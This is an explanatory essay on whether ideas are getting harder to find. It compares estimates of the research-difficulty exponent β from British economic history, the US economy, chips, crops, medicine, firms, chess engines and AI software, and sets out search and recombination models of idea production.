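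Suppose that growth sped up only because θ jumped 2.5-fold in 1810, while effort kept growing just fast enough to sustain the old growth rate of 2% a decade. Growth would have risen to 5% at once and then slowed. It would have fallen to 3.5% by 1864 if β were 3.1, but only after more than three centuries if β were 0.5. The estimates for England end in 1870, and they put growth after 1810 anywhere from 3% to 8% a decade, so they cover too short a period and are too uncertain to show whether growth was slowing.

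British growth continued for much longer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences puts growth in GDP per person at around 1.5% a year over the past two centuries. If β was anywhere near 3, a single improvement in θ around 1810 could not have sustained that growth. But research effort also kept growing, so long-lasting growth doesn't show that β had fallen.

*Four Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Madsen, Ang and Banerjee, 2010) uses patents to study growth from 1620 to 2006. It finds that labour productivity grew by 0.07% a year until 1825, then by 1.28% until 1890 and by 1.49% after that. This take-off comes two centuries later than the one in TFP because population growth offset most of the early gains. Between 1760 and 1813, people invented much more, but the population grew so fast that output per worker fell.

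Madsen and colleagues tested whether this history fits Charles Jones's theory, in which β is positive, or the rival "Schumpeterian" theory, in which a growing economy spreads its researchers over more products. They used the number of patent applications to measure research effort and the size of the labour force to measure the number of products. They reasoned that productivity should grow faster when patent applications were growing faster if Jones was right, and when there were more patent applications per worker if the Schumpeterian theory was right.

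In Madsen and colleagues' regressions, patents per worker predicted productivity growth in nearly every period they tried, while growth in patenting did not. The result held when they controlled for coal production, urbanisation, trade barriers and farming's share of the economy. Coal had no clear effect of its own, which might mean it mattered only because people had invented ways to use it. They concluded that the evidence strongly favours the Schumpeterian theory, and therefore a β of zero at the level of individual products.

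This conclusion is too strong. The Schumpeterian theory predicts that patents rise in proportion to the labour force in the long run. Madsen and colleagues found that patents rose by 2.2% to 3.3% for each 1% rise in the labour force. Patents per worker climbed for almost three centuries and levelled off only around 1890. Their regressions also overpredict some of the changes they are meant to explain. Growth in output per worker was 1.1 percentage points higher in 1851–1915 than in 1760–1850, but the estimated effects of patents and slower population growth add up to 3.3 points.

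The test also suits Jones's theory poorly, because Madsen and colleagues compared changes over five-year intervals, while in the theory productivity growth follows the growth of research effort only in the long run. During a long acceleration like Britain's, more research per worker could coincide with faster productivity growth even if β was well above zero.

Patents are also an odd measure of effort, since people file them after they have found an idea. Madsen and colleagues defend using them partly with modern evidence that patents rise in proportion to research spending. If this relationship did not hold in the eighteenth century, their results could simply mean that productivity grew faster when people had more ideas, however much effort those ideas took.

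## Estimates for the modern economy and for single fields

Estimates of β for the whole US economy since the 1930s range from about 2.5 to 5.4, depending on reasonable choices of data and method, and estimates for single fields vary much more. The modern era should still give the best estimates, because economists can use what companies and governments spent on research, whereas for industrial Britain they have to guess at research effort from patents or population.

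### How Bloom and colleagues get 3.1

Bloom and colleagues start with investment in "intellectual property products" in the US national accounts. Most of this is research and development, but the category also includes software, music, books and films. They divide this investment by a wage, measured as the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. They had no earnings series for the early 1930s, so they assumed that graduates' pay had moved in line with GDP per person.

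Dividing research spending by wages, and not just correcting it for inflation, prevents rising pay from looking like a fall in research productivity. Pay rises as an economy grows. Even if a fixed number of researchers could sustain steady growth, their salaries would go up every year, so inflation-adjusted research spending would rise while growth stayed the same, and research productivity would appear to fall.

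Measured this way, US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year. TFP growth fell by a little under half. Together these changes account for the 41-fold fall in research productivity, which halved about every 13 years. With λ at 1, β is the fall in research productivity divided by the rise in technology, both in logarithms:

β = ln(41) ÷ ln(rise in TFP)

The natural logarithm of 41 is 3.7, so a β of 3.1 corresponds to a 3.3-fold rise in TFP. The 2017 draft of the study reported the same 41-fold fall but a β of 3.4, so the decimal place in β is not very reliable.

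Most of the 41-fold fall comes from the growth in effort, so the result is sensitive to the duplication exponent, λ. The same figures would give a β of about 2.4 if λ were 0.75 and about 1.8 if λ were 0.5. If effort had no effect on technology, the slowdown in TFP growth alone would give a β of 0.5.

Bloom and colleagues give several reasons for setting λ to 1. Their wage adjustment already allows for less talented recruits, duplication may matter less when research expands gradually, and economists do not agree on any other value. However, evidence from other studies suggests a lower value. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at a given time.

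An earlier meta-analysis by the same pair, from 2018, found that returns diminish only weakly as the stock of ideas grows, which suggests that β is positive but small. This value is hard to compare with 3.1 because such studies often measure ideas by counting patents, and a stock of patents is on a different scale from TFP.

### Other estimates for the United States

The table shows how the estimate for the whole US economy changes with the measure of effort and the statistical method.

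| Method | β |
|---|---|
| Research spending ÷ graduate wages | 3.1 |
| Same, with wages assumed to grow 1% a year faster | 2.5 |
| Research spending ÷ GDP per person | 2.6 |
| Research effort measured in output (Roodman) | 4.0 |
| Average growth of effort ÷ average growth of TFP, 1948–2014 | 3.7 |
| Maximum likelihood, with λ also estimated | 5.4 |

The figures of 2.5 and 2.6 come from *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019). Both include a rough correction for the possibility that the average graduate had become less able. The correction adds 1% a year to wage growth, which makes research effort grow more slowly.

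Roodman's figure is higher because he measures research effort in output instead of people, and output per person has grown. If wages rise as fast as TFP, this adds exactly 1 to β. His measure suits a model in which people reinvest a share of their output in research. Measuring effort in people is more useful for comparing a modern laboratory with a village of farmers, since there is no record of what the farmers spent on looking for ideas.

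American companies also use research done abroad, which the US accounts leave out. The number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has risen 3.4-fold since 1981. With China and Russia included, the number rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues conclude that they would have found a similar or larger fall in research productivity if they had used these broader counts.

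The last estimate in the table is very imprecise. Erdil and colleagues used the same US data but allowed for random shocks that feed into later growth, then looked for the values of λ and β that made the actual path of TFP most likely. Their best fit was a β of 5.42 (standard error 2.51) and a λ of 1.33 (standard error 0.82). A 95% range for β would run from about 0.5 to 10.

The range is so wide because effort and TFP both grew fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.974. This makes it hard to tell whether rapid growth in effort offset a high β or slow progress reflected a low λ. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations.

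The ratio of the two exponents, r, is easier to estimate. After excluding results with a negative λ (which would mean that more research slows progress), they put r at about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056. With λ at 1, this gives a β of 4.0, or 3.3 to 5.1 within one standard error. But this still assumes that effort drives TFP. They found little evidence for that, and could not reject a λ of zero at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

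According to the science blog Nintil, Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund applied the method of Bloom and colleagues to firms in Germany and China in 2020, and found that research productivity was falling there, as in the United States. This makes it less likely that the decline has a purely American cause. It does not show that the three countries have the same β, since research productivity can fall quickly even when β is low, as it did for computer chips.

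### Whether β has changed since the 1930s

If β were a fixed property of ideas, estimates of it should be roughly the same in each part of the modern era. Bloom and colleagues report that research productivity fell 8.0-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s, including a 1.7-fold fall after the 1980s. The total fall from the 1930s was 41-fold, so we can work out the fall in each of three periods. In the table, we combine these falls with the rise in TFP implied by Philippon's straight-line trends. We assume that λ is 1 and θ is constant.

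| Period | Fall in research productivity | Rise in TFP | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s to 1960s | 5.1-fold | 1.93-fold | 2.5 |
| 1960s to 1980s | 4.7-fold | 1.34-fold | 5.3 |
| 1980s to 2000s | 1.7-fold | 1.28-fold | 2.2 |

β more than doubles and then falls back, so there is no steady trend. The high value in the middle reflects the productivity slowdown of the 1970s, when TFP growth dropped and research effort kept rising. If ideas had suddenly become much harder to find in those years, it would be odd for them to become easier again afterwards. A temporary fall in θ, or some problem with TFP that had nothing to do with research, seems more likely.

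These estimates are also fragile because TFP rose so little within each period. Recessions or oil prices could easily throw off a single decade's growth rate by a third. If TFP growth in the 1980s had been a third higher, the last two values would be 4.3 and 3.3, which is much closer to a constant β.

Splitting the data further makes the problem worse. TFP growth recovered so strongly in the 1990s that research productivity was slightly higher than in the 1980s, even though research effort had increased. As with cancer research before the mid-1980s, a constant positive β can explain this only if θ rose, and economists often credit computers. The US data fit a β of about 3 throughout the era only if θ varied a good deal.

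### Chips

The best-known single-field result is for computer chips, where Bloom and colleagues found a β of 0.2. They added up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, and had to decide how much of it went toward fitting more transistors on a chip. Intel, for example, had 75% of its patents in semiconductors in 1970 and 8% in 2010. Weighting each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents reduces the fall in research productivity from 18-fold to 8-fold, while counting only Intel increases it to 347-fold.

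These totals differ widely, but the effect on β is smaller because transistor counts grew by about 35% a year. The Intel figure, a fall of 13.6% a year, gives a β of only 0.39, and the 8-fold fall gives 0.14.

Nintil asks whether Intel had become worse at research. Intel's research budget rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while that of its rival AMD rose only 2.4-fold. But AMD buys its manufacturing from the Taiwanese company TSMC, so the two budgets cover different work. Nintil therefore counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, whose combined research effort, adjusted for wages, rose 8.1-fold between 1995 and 2015. If the number of transistors on a chip grew 35% a year, it rose about 400-fold over those years, which implies a β of 0.35. So β for chips is well below 1 with or without Intel, though some of the fall in research productivity may be due to Intel's own decline rather than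 to ideas getting harder to find.

### Crops

For crops, which research is counted matters far more. Bloom and colleagues measured progress by yield per acre, which roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015 for all four crops they studied. The table gives their estimates of β for 1969–2009.

| Crop | Counting research on seeds only | Adding research on crop protection |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 7.2 | 4.5 |
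| Soybeans | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Wheat | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| Cotton | 2.5 | −0.9 |

Research on cotton seeds rose 10.6-fold over those forty years, but research on seeds and crop protection together rose only 1.7-fold. Cotton yields were also growing faster by the end of the period. By the broader measure, yield growth therefore increased more than research effort, and the estimate of β was negative. Forty years is probably too short a period to estimate β from yields, which also depend on the weather and on what farmers choose to plant. It seems less likely that cotton breeders were finding ideas ever more easily while soybean breeders were finding them harder to come by.

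Erdil and colleagues point out that in a young field, a narrow measure of research starts from a very low base and can grow much faster than a broad one. Seed research grew quickly partly because so little of it existed in 1969. If breeders also used results from general plant science, which grew more slowly, the estimates in the first column are too high.

### Medicine

The data on medical research do not yield a β, because Bloom and colleagues measured progress in absolute terms, such as the number of new drugs approved. They do show that research productivity can be unsteady. The drug industry's research effort rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014. Approvals per unit of effort fell 11-fold by 2007 but then partly recovered, leaving a 5-fold fall over the whole period. If drug discovery simply gets harder with each drug found, it should not have become easier after 2007. A count of approvals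 also gives minor and major drugs equal weight.

For cancer, the estimated fall in research productivity depends on which publications count as research effort. Years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than eight per published clinical trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006, but clinical trials had become a much more common kind of publication. Between 1975 and 2006, research productivity fell 4.8-fold if only trials count as effort and 1.2-fold if all cancer publications do.

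### Firms

Case studies may not be typical of the economy, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at publicly traded American firms that reported research spending. They measured a firm's progress by its growth over a decade in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per employee. For the 469 firms whose sales they could follow across three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average and research productivity fell 9.2-fold, which gives a β of 1.1. The other three measures gave β values between 0.9 and 1.8. Research productivity rose at about 12% of the 469 firms and was roughly constant at 4%.

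Many firms go public while they are expanding fast and slow down once they have saturated their market, which would look like falling research productivity even if research had nothing to do with it. Bloom and colleagues also left out any decade in which a firm shrank, on the grounds that innovation doesn't make firms smaller. When they included those decades as 1% growth and capped the same number of the fastest growers, research productivity fell by 8.9% a year instead of 11.1%. The fall seems real, but the β of 1.1 probably also reflects some of the normal slowdown in growth as firms age.

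### Chess engines

Chess programs have better data than almost any other kind of software. Volunteers have improved the free chess engine Stockfish since 2013, and they measure how much stronger each new version is. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains in playing strength into the extra computing that would have had the same effect. They measured effort by the number of tests that volunteers ran each day to check proposed changes.

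The estimates for Stockfish are a β of 0.48 and a λ of 0.39, with standard errors below 0.1 for both. The US estimate of 3.1 for β assumes a λ of 1, so it is fairer to compare returns to research, r, which is 0.83 for Stockfish and about 0.3 for the US economy. If λ were 1 for Stockfish too, an r of 0.83 would mean a β of about 1.2.

A simple calculation from the same data badly overestimates r. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full model. The calculation requires steady growth, which Stockfish had not reached. In 2020, for example, its efficiency jumped when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

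Effort has a statistically significant effect on progress here, unlike in the US data. Causation could still run the other way, since volunteers may run more tests when they have promising ideas. In that case the estimate of λ, and therefore of r, could be too high or too low.

### Other software and AI

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They combined each average with the number of people publishing on the subject and estimated r by Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. The table gives their central estimates of r, and the last column gives the β that each estimate implies if λ is 1.

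| Field | Years for efficiency to double | r (90% range) | β if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.75 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 0.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.9 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 0.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 2 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 0.3 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 0.9 |

Computer vision is software that interprets images, and reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. Linear programming finds the best way to divide limited resources, such as trucks among delivery routes.

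Erdil and colleagues also estimated β directly and got values very close to 1 for computer vision and reinforcement learning. These values should not count as measurements, because the range they started from already had a median of 1 and a single data point can move it only a little. The 90% range for computer vision runs from 0.2 to 4, which includes the estimates for both chips and the US economy.

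The figure for logic solvers is weaker still. In one paper, researchers judged that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this judgment with Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double every two years, to get a two-year doubling time for the solvers.

The data for these fields also measure different kinds of efficiency. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that the computer vision data measure the computing needed for training, while the reinforcement learning data measure how many examples a program needs. The chess data measure the computing needed to run a finished program. Epoch AI gives the most weight to the data on Stockfish, a chess program, because they are the best.

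Estimates for language models are similarly uncertain. When effort is measured by published papers, the central estimate of r is above 1. Effort can also be measured by a single company's resources. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew roughly 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the computing needed to train a model to a given standard fell about threefold a year. If computing makes up two thirds of research effort and staff the rest, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. That gives an r of 0.96, or a β of just over 1 if λ is 1.

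This calculation depends on rough inputs. If training efficiency had improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, r would be about 1.6. Counting only OpenAI's resources also leaves out academics and other companies, whose ideas it could use for free. Their effort probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r. Counting papers is imperfect too, because language model researchers borrow from other fields and companies do not publish everything they find.

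Both methods assume that efficiency improved at a constant rate, because nobody has a reliable year-by-year series. If progress has sped up, for example since developers began training models to reason at length before answering, a single average would not show it. At most, these estimates support the conclusion that β for AI software is probably lower than 3 when technology is measured by computing efficiency.

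### How much of the spread comes from units

Taken at face value, estimates of β range from −0.9 for cotton to 7.2 for corn. The estimate is 0.2 for chips, about 1 for firms and 3.1 for the US economy. The estimates differ partly because technology is measured on different scales.

The whole gap between the firm and national estimates of β could come from measuring firms by sales rather than productivity. A firm with a slightly better product can win many customers from its rivals, so its sales may grow much faster than its productivity. If a 1% improvement in productivity raises sales by 3%, a β of 1.1 for sales becomes 3.3 for productivity, which is almost the same as the national figure. The 3% is only an illustration, but not an unreasonable one.

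The estimates for crops all use yield per acre, so units don't explain the differences among them. The amount of research that Bloom and colleagues counted has a large effect on these estimates, and so does the short period they cover.

Bloom and colleagues also made estimates for chips and farming using TFP. The table gives β for each, with their two alternative measures of wages.

| Sector | Wages growing 1% faster | GDP per person |
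|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Farming, counting US research, 1970–2007 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Farming, counting global research, 1980–2010 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Semiconductors, 1975–2011 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

On the TFP scale, farming's β looks much like that of the rest of the economy, and the extreme values for single crops disappear. The β for semiconductors is still only about an eighth of the figure for the economy, up from about a twelfth when measured by transistor density. TFP for chips depends on how statisticians adjust prices for quality, which is hard for a product that improves so fast, but any error in the adjustment would have to be very large to explain the whole eightfold difference.

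The same check isn't possible for software, because nobody can convert computing efficiency into usefulness. If usefulness rose only with the cube root of efficiency, a β of 1 would become 3, the same as for the economy as a whole.

At least one large difference remains that units are unlikely to explain. Ideas for better chips may run out more slowly. θ may also have risen faster in the chip industry, for instance because engineers design each generation of chips on computers that run on the previous generation, or because research in other fields helped them.

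### The economy-wide exponent as an average

If fields differ, the figure for the whole economy depends on how much each contributes. Bloom and colleagues mention a growth model by Rachel Ngai and Roberto Samaniego in which each kind of good has its own β. In such a model, chips improve quickly because their β is low, while aircraft speed improves slowly because its β is high.

A simple version shows how the averaging works. Suppose that λ is 1 and research effort grows at the same rate in every field. Technology in each field then grows at that rate divided by the field's own β. If TFP growth for the whole economy is the average across fields, weighted by each field's share of the economy (s), then:

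economy-wide β = 1 ÷ (s₁ ÷ β₁ + s₂ ÷ β₂ + ...)

Fields with a low β strongly influence this average because they account for so much of the growth. The table shows an economy with two sectors, one with a β of 0.3, like semiconductors, and one with a β of 4.

| Share of the economy with β = 0.3 | Economy-wide β |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 |
| 5% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1.8 |

The economy-wide β halves as the fast-improving sector grows from 1% to 10% of the economy, even though ideas have not become easier to find in either sector. A sector's weight in the average could also fall, because people may spend a smaller share of their income on a product once it becomes very cheap. The recovery in the 1990s may have come from such a change in weights, since computers were becoming a larger part of the economy, but one decade is too little evidence to rule out other explanations.

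New fields make the average harder to interpret. Steam power, electricity and semiconductors each made new ideas possible, so returns could diminish within every field while the economy as a whole kept finding ideas as easily as ever. Bloom and colleagues looked at the whole US economy partly to test this, and the 41-fold fall in research productivity shows that new fields have not appeared fast enough to make up for the old ones. They note that if all the growth in research went into improving existing products, a constant number of people may have been creating new ones with no loss of productivity. They consider this unlikely, because a growing population should put more people into both kinds of research.

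Averaging across fields makes it hard to compare β between eras, because the mix of fields changes. Farmers in 1000 BCE were mostly improving crops, animals and simple tools, while modern researchers work on drugs, chips and software. If economists found a β of 1.5 for the farming era and 3 for today, this change in what people were trying to improve could explain the gap. Even a β of 3 for both eras could be a coincidence, because the two estimates would average over quite different mixes of fields.

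A better test would follow one field through several eras. Crop yields are the obvious choice because people have tried to raise them for about ten thousand years and a bushel of wheat has stayed much the same. But data on the effort involved is missing, since medieval account books, for example, don't include the hours farmers spent choosing which seed to keep.

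## Explanations from the structure of possible ideas

The simplest reason for β to stay the same across eras would be that it depends on the ideas, not on who looks for them. Foragers and engineers both find the easy ideas first, leaving harder ones for everyone after them. The economist Robert Gordon makes a similar claim about the century after 1870, when great inventions such as electricity and the car "could only happen once". Freethink's *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* replies that every invention happens only once. That is true, but future inventions could still be smaller or harder to reach than past ones.

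β is constant only if the difficulty also rises by the same factor with every doubling of technology, and most arrangements of possible ideas would not produce that.

### Drawing ideas at random

In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, an early version of an influential 1997 article, Kortum (1994) assumes that each researcher occasionally has an idea for making some product, and that the idea's quality is a random draw from a distribution that never changes. If the idea beats every earlier idea for that product, people use it and its inventor gets a patent, but otherwise it is worthless.

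After n ideas, the chance that the next one is the best yet is about 1/n, whatever the distribution of idea quality. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, compares this to weather records. After a thousand days, the chance that today is the hottest is about one in a thousand. If only ideas that beat the best so far earn patents, the same number of researchers will earn fewer patents as past ideas accumulate. Kortum wanted to explain why American inventors received about 40,000 patents a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985, although the number of researchers had grown enormously. In his model, if research effort grows at a steady rate, the stock of past ideas eventually grows at the same rate, and the number of patents per year stays constant.

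The distribution matters for how much better each new record is. Suppose that the chance of an idea being better than x is x^(−k), which is a power law. A higher k means a thinner tail, with fewer outstanding ideas. The best of n ideas is then typically the quality that one idea in n exceeds, so n × A^(−k) is about 1, and:

A = n^(1/k)

If each researcher has one idea a year, n rises by R a year. The growth rate of A is 1/k times the growth rate of n:

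growth rate of A = (1/k) × R ÷ n = (1/k) × R × A^(−k)

This is the idea production function with λ = 1, θ = 1/k and β = k. A power law therefore gives a constant difficulty exponent, β, equal to the tail index, k.

Now suppose the tail is exponential, so that the chance of beating x is e^(−x/s), where s sets the scale. The best of n ideas is about s × ln n, and the same steps give:

growth rate of A = (s ÷ A) × R × e^(−A/s)

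A 1% rise in A now lowers growth per researcher by (1 + A/s)%, so β equals 1 + A/s, or 1 + ln n, and rises as technology advances. The table compares the two cases, with k = 3 and s = 1.

| Ideas tried | Best idea, power law | β | Best idea, exponential | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| 8,000 | 20 | 3 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 64,000 | 40 | 3 | 11.1 | 12.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 3 | 13.8 | 14.8 |

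Under the power law, each doubling of technology takes eight times as many ideas as the last. Under the exponential, each doubling requires squaring the number of ideas, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion. Random search with an exponential tail gives values of β far above the American estimate of 3.1 once people have tried even a few hundred ideas.

However, the shape of the tail depends on the units. If the logarithm of quality has an exponential tail, quality itself has a power-law tail. Kortum shows that the power law is the only distribution in which a new record beats the old one by the same percentage on average, however good the old one was. The exponential is the only one in which the average improvement is the same absolute amount. The dispute over whether to measure corn yields in bushels or percentages is therefore also about which tail to expect. β can be constant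 on the TFP scale only if the tail is a power law on that scale.

Growth in other search models also depends on the tail of the distribution of ideas. In an extension of the model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), experts learn on the job and also draw new ideas from a hidden distribution. Growth continues indefinitely if that distribution has a power-law tail, but fades to zero if the tail is thinner.

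### Combining ingredients

Jones was uncomfortable assuming a power law. Economists usually explain power laws, such as those for city sizes and incomes, as a result of growth, so it seemed odd to need one to explain growth. He proposed instead that ideas are recipes. Gutenberg's press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press.

If a recipe can either include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes. With an exponential tail, the best of them has a quality of:

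A = s × ln(2^N) = 0.69 × s × N

Technology is now proportional to the number of ingredients. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, the best of which has a quality of 13.9 if s is 1. Forty ingredients make about a trillion recipes, with a best quality of 27.7. Doubling the ingredients squares the number of recipes, and with an exponential tail, squaring the number of recipes doubles the best quality.

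The value of β then depends on how hard it is to add ingredients. In Jones's model, adding one means learning how good all the new recipes are. Suppose that the growth rate of N is proportional to R^λ × N^(−γ), where γ (gamma) is 1 if each researcher adds a fixed number of ingredients a year. With an exponential tail, β equals γ, so it is also 1. For tails that fall off as e^(−x^w), the best recipe improves in proportion to N^(1/w), and:

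β = w × γ

A normal distribution behaves like w = 2. It gives a β of 2 if γ is 1, and the modern β of 3.1 if γ is 1.55. Jones notes that research teams have grown and that patents combine more technologies than they used to, which would fit a γ above 1.

The model still works only if the distribution of recipe quality has the right kind of tail. Jones works out how fast the best recipe improves for several distributions, and the table shows the results converted into values of β, with λ and γ both set to 1. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model human lifespans, has a very thin tail.

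| Distribution of quality | β if researchers test ideas one at a time | β if researchers add ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | k | 0 |
| Lognormal | Rises slowly | Falls towards 0 |
| Exponential | Rises | 1 |
| Normal | Rises | 2 |
| Gompertz | Rises | Rises |

Combinations make a constant β possible for several common distributions, but not all. With a power law, their effect is so strong that β is zero and any steady increase in the number of researchers makes growth explode.

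A more serious problem is that someone has to evaluate all these recipes. Just 266 ingredients can be combined in about as many ways as there are atoms in the observable universe. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on combinatorial models, points out that if testing each combination took real resources, those resources could not grow fast enough and progress would slow. If quality follows a standard bell curve, one combination in six beats a technology with a quality of 1, but fewer than one in three million beats a quality of 5. β would then rise, as in the middle column of the table.

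Jones replies that people can discard bad recipes almost instantly. He cites the economist George Akerlof's remark that most combinations must be like chicken ice cream. Chess grandmasters often find the best move after examining only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations, so fast screening isn't absurd. But if Jones is right, a β near 1 depends both on the ideas themselves and on how well people screen them. A society that had to test its recipes by trial and error could face a much higher β than one with good theories, even if both searched the same set.

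### When the number of combinations stops mattering

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built a growth model in which new ideas come from combining existing ones, which he compared to crossing plant varieties at a breeding station. He concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, not the supply of potential ideas.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example that starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of these are useful, people gain 49 new ideas, and the next round has 6,076 untested pairs, which yield another 61. The stock of ideas grows roughly exponentially for about five rounds, then much faster. There are 1.6 million pairs to test in round five and 153 million in round six. If each test costs $1 million, the whole American economy of 2020 could pay for only 21 million a year. Once there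 are more pairs than that, progress depends on how many tests people can afford.

An economist measuring technology by the number of ideas would find that β was about zero in the early rounds, then negative as growth exploded. Once effort became the constraint, each test would still have a 1% chance of success, so a fixed effort would add a fixed number of ideas and β would be 1. β would have changed twice without any change in the ideas. In a related model by Ajay Agrawal and co-authors, progress slows as people gradually lose the ability to sort through the growing set of combinations.

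*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) applies the explosive phase to the whole human past. In each period there is a small fixed chance that people modify a good into something better, and smaller chances that they usefully combine two, three or four goods. The number of goods grows slowly for millennia and then takes off. Koppl and colleagues argue that this made an industrial revolution inevitable somewhere, whatever the institutions. They retell a Roman story in which Caesar has the inventor of unbreakable glass killed to protect the value of gold. Such acts lower the chance that a combination succeeds, but in the model they only delay the take-off.

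This process has been the same for 200,000 years, which implies a constant exponent, but the model gives that exponent the wrong value. When there are many goods, most possible combinations contain four of them, so the number of combinations rises with the fourth power of the number of goods. The growth rate then rises with the third power, which means that β is about −3. The number of researchers has no effect, so λ is 0. Kremer rejected this pair of values because modern growth has not sped up as they imply. The model also does not explain why, among the five lands cut off by rising seas, larger ones had more advanced technology. Weitzman's limit on testing could explain why growth stopped accelerating, but only if growth depends on research effort, which this model leaves out.

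### New fields

In the models so far, inventors search a fixed set of ideas. But the discovery of electricity, for instance, gave inventors many easy new things to try. Olsson (2005), in *Technological Opportunity and Growth*, treats technological opportunity as a resource that people can use up in the short run and renew in the long run. He represents ideas as points in a space. Incremental inventions lie between existing ideas, so inventors eventually fill the gaps. Radical innovations draw on chance discoveries outside the known region and open new gaps.

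The depletion of old opportunities may itself prompt these renewals. In *Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?* (Olsson, 2001), radical innovation is costly and risky, so it is worthwhile only when incremental work has nearly exhausted the existing opportunities and profits have fallen. An estimate of β from a single cycle would then be too high, because it would cover the depletion of one set of opportunities but not the renewal that followed.

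Growiec and Schumacher (2012), in *Technological opportunity, long-run growth, and convergence*, put the idea into two equations. If B is the stock of opportunity, then:

yearly increase in A = c₁ × (incremental effort)^λ × B^m

yearly increase in B = c₂ × (radical effort)^λ × A^v − yearly increase in A

The constants c₁ and c₂ set the pace of each kind of work. The exponents m and v are both between 0 and 1, where m measures how much opportunity helps incremental inventors and v measures how much existing knowledge helps radical ones. If m is larger than v, people use up opportunity faster than they renew it, and growth eventually stops. If the two are equal, A and B grow together, and the economy behaves as if it had a single constant exponent of 1 − m. An economist who fits one equation to data from an economy where m is larger would therefore miss that growth will stop. Growiec and Schumacher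 warn that estimates based on the single equation may be systematically wrong for this reason.

Whether a new field changes β or θ depends on how often new fields arrive. In Kortum's model with k = 3, a new field that doubles the quality of every idea researchers draw makes each draw eight times as likely to beat the current best. Growth therefore also rises eightfold with the same number of researchers, then returns to its original rate once technology has doubled. The new field has raised θ once and left k unchanged.

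If progress keeps producing new fields, the effect lasts. If each doubling of technology opens fields that make every draw 41% better, the chance of success falls by a factor of 2.8 instead of eight, and the measured β is 1.5. The arithmetic is the same as for Mokyr's feedback between science and invention. A third possibility is that a new field has its own tail, as chips may have. The economy-wide exponent then changes only because the mix of fields has changed.

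American research productivity has fallen despite the opening of new fields, but new fields could still have kept the overall β down to 3.1 if β was higher within each field. The 3.1 would then partly reflect how often people open new fields, and there is no obvious reason for that rate to be the same in 1000 BCE as in 1950.

Some evidence suggests that renewal has weakened. Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, found that American patents have made fewer and fewer novel connections between technologies since the 1950s. Jones cites research that seems to show the opposite, with the share of patents based on a new combination rising from 50% in the nineteenth century to more than 75% in recent decades. The two findings may be compatible, because a patent that combines ten technologies is probably a new combination as a whole even if inventors have already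 connected every pair of them.

The ingredients of new ideas are easier to identify in medicinal chemistry than in patent classes. *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) breaks anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that give a molecule its properties. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% were new combinations of groups found in earlier drugs, while 13% contained a new group, and that share was falling. In the paper's growth model, removing recombination cuts growth by 80% in the short run and eventually to zero, because new groups become so hard to find. This is good evidence that recombination can sustain progress for decades after new ingredients become scarce, but it comes from one small class of drugs, and the long-run result depends on the model.

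### Whether the tail is really a power law

Nobody can observe the tail directly, because the ideas that matter for future growth are better than any found so far, and few inventors write down the ideas they reject. The best alternative is to test it indirectly, since different tails imply different patterns of improvement. With a power law and a k of 3.1, half of all new records should improve on the old technique by at least 25% in any era, and a constant flow of new records is enough for steady growth. In Jones's model, improvements get smaller in percentage terms, so steady growth needs more and more of them.

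Patent counts fit Jones's account better than Kortum's. The United States granted 390,000 patents in 2019, about half of them to foreign inventors, and Jones calculates that in Kortum's model the rise in patents would have made growth about eight times faster. Changes in patent law may account for some of the rise, but patenting also grew in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before the largest increases. The number of "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century. But it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980, which doesn't fit Jones's steady increase either.

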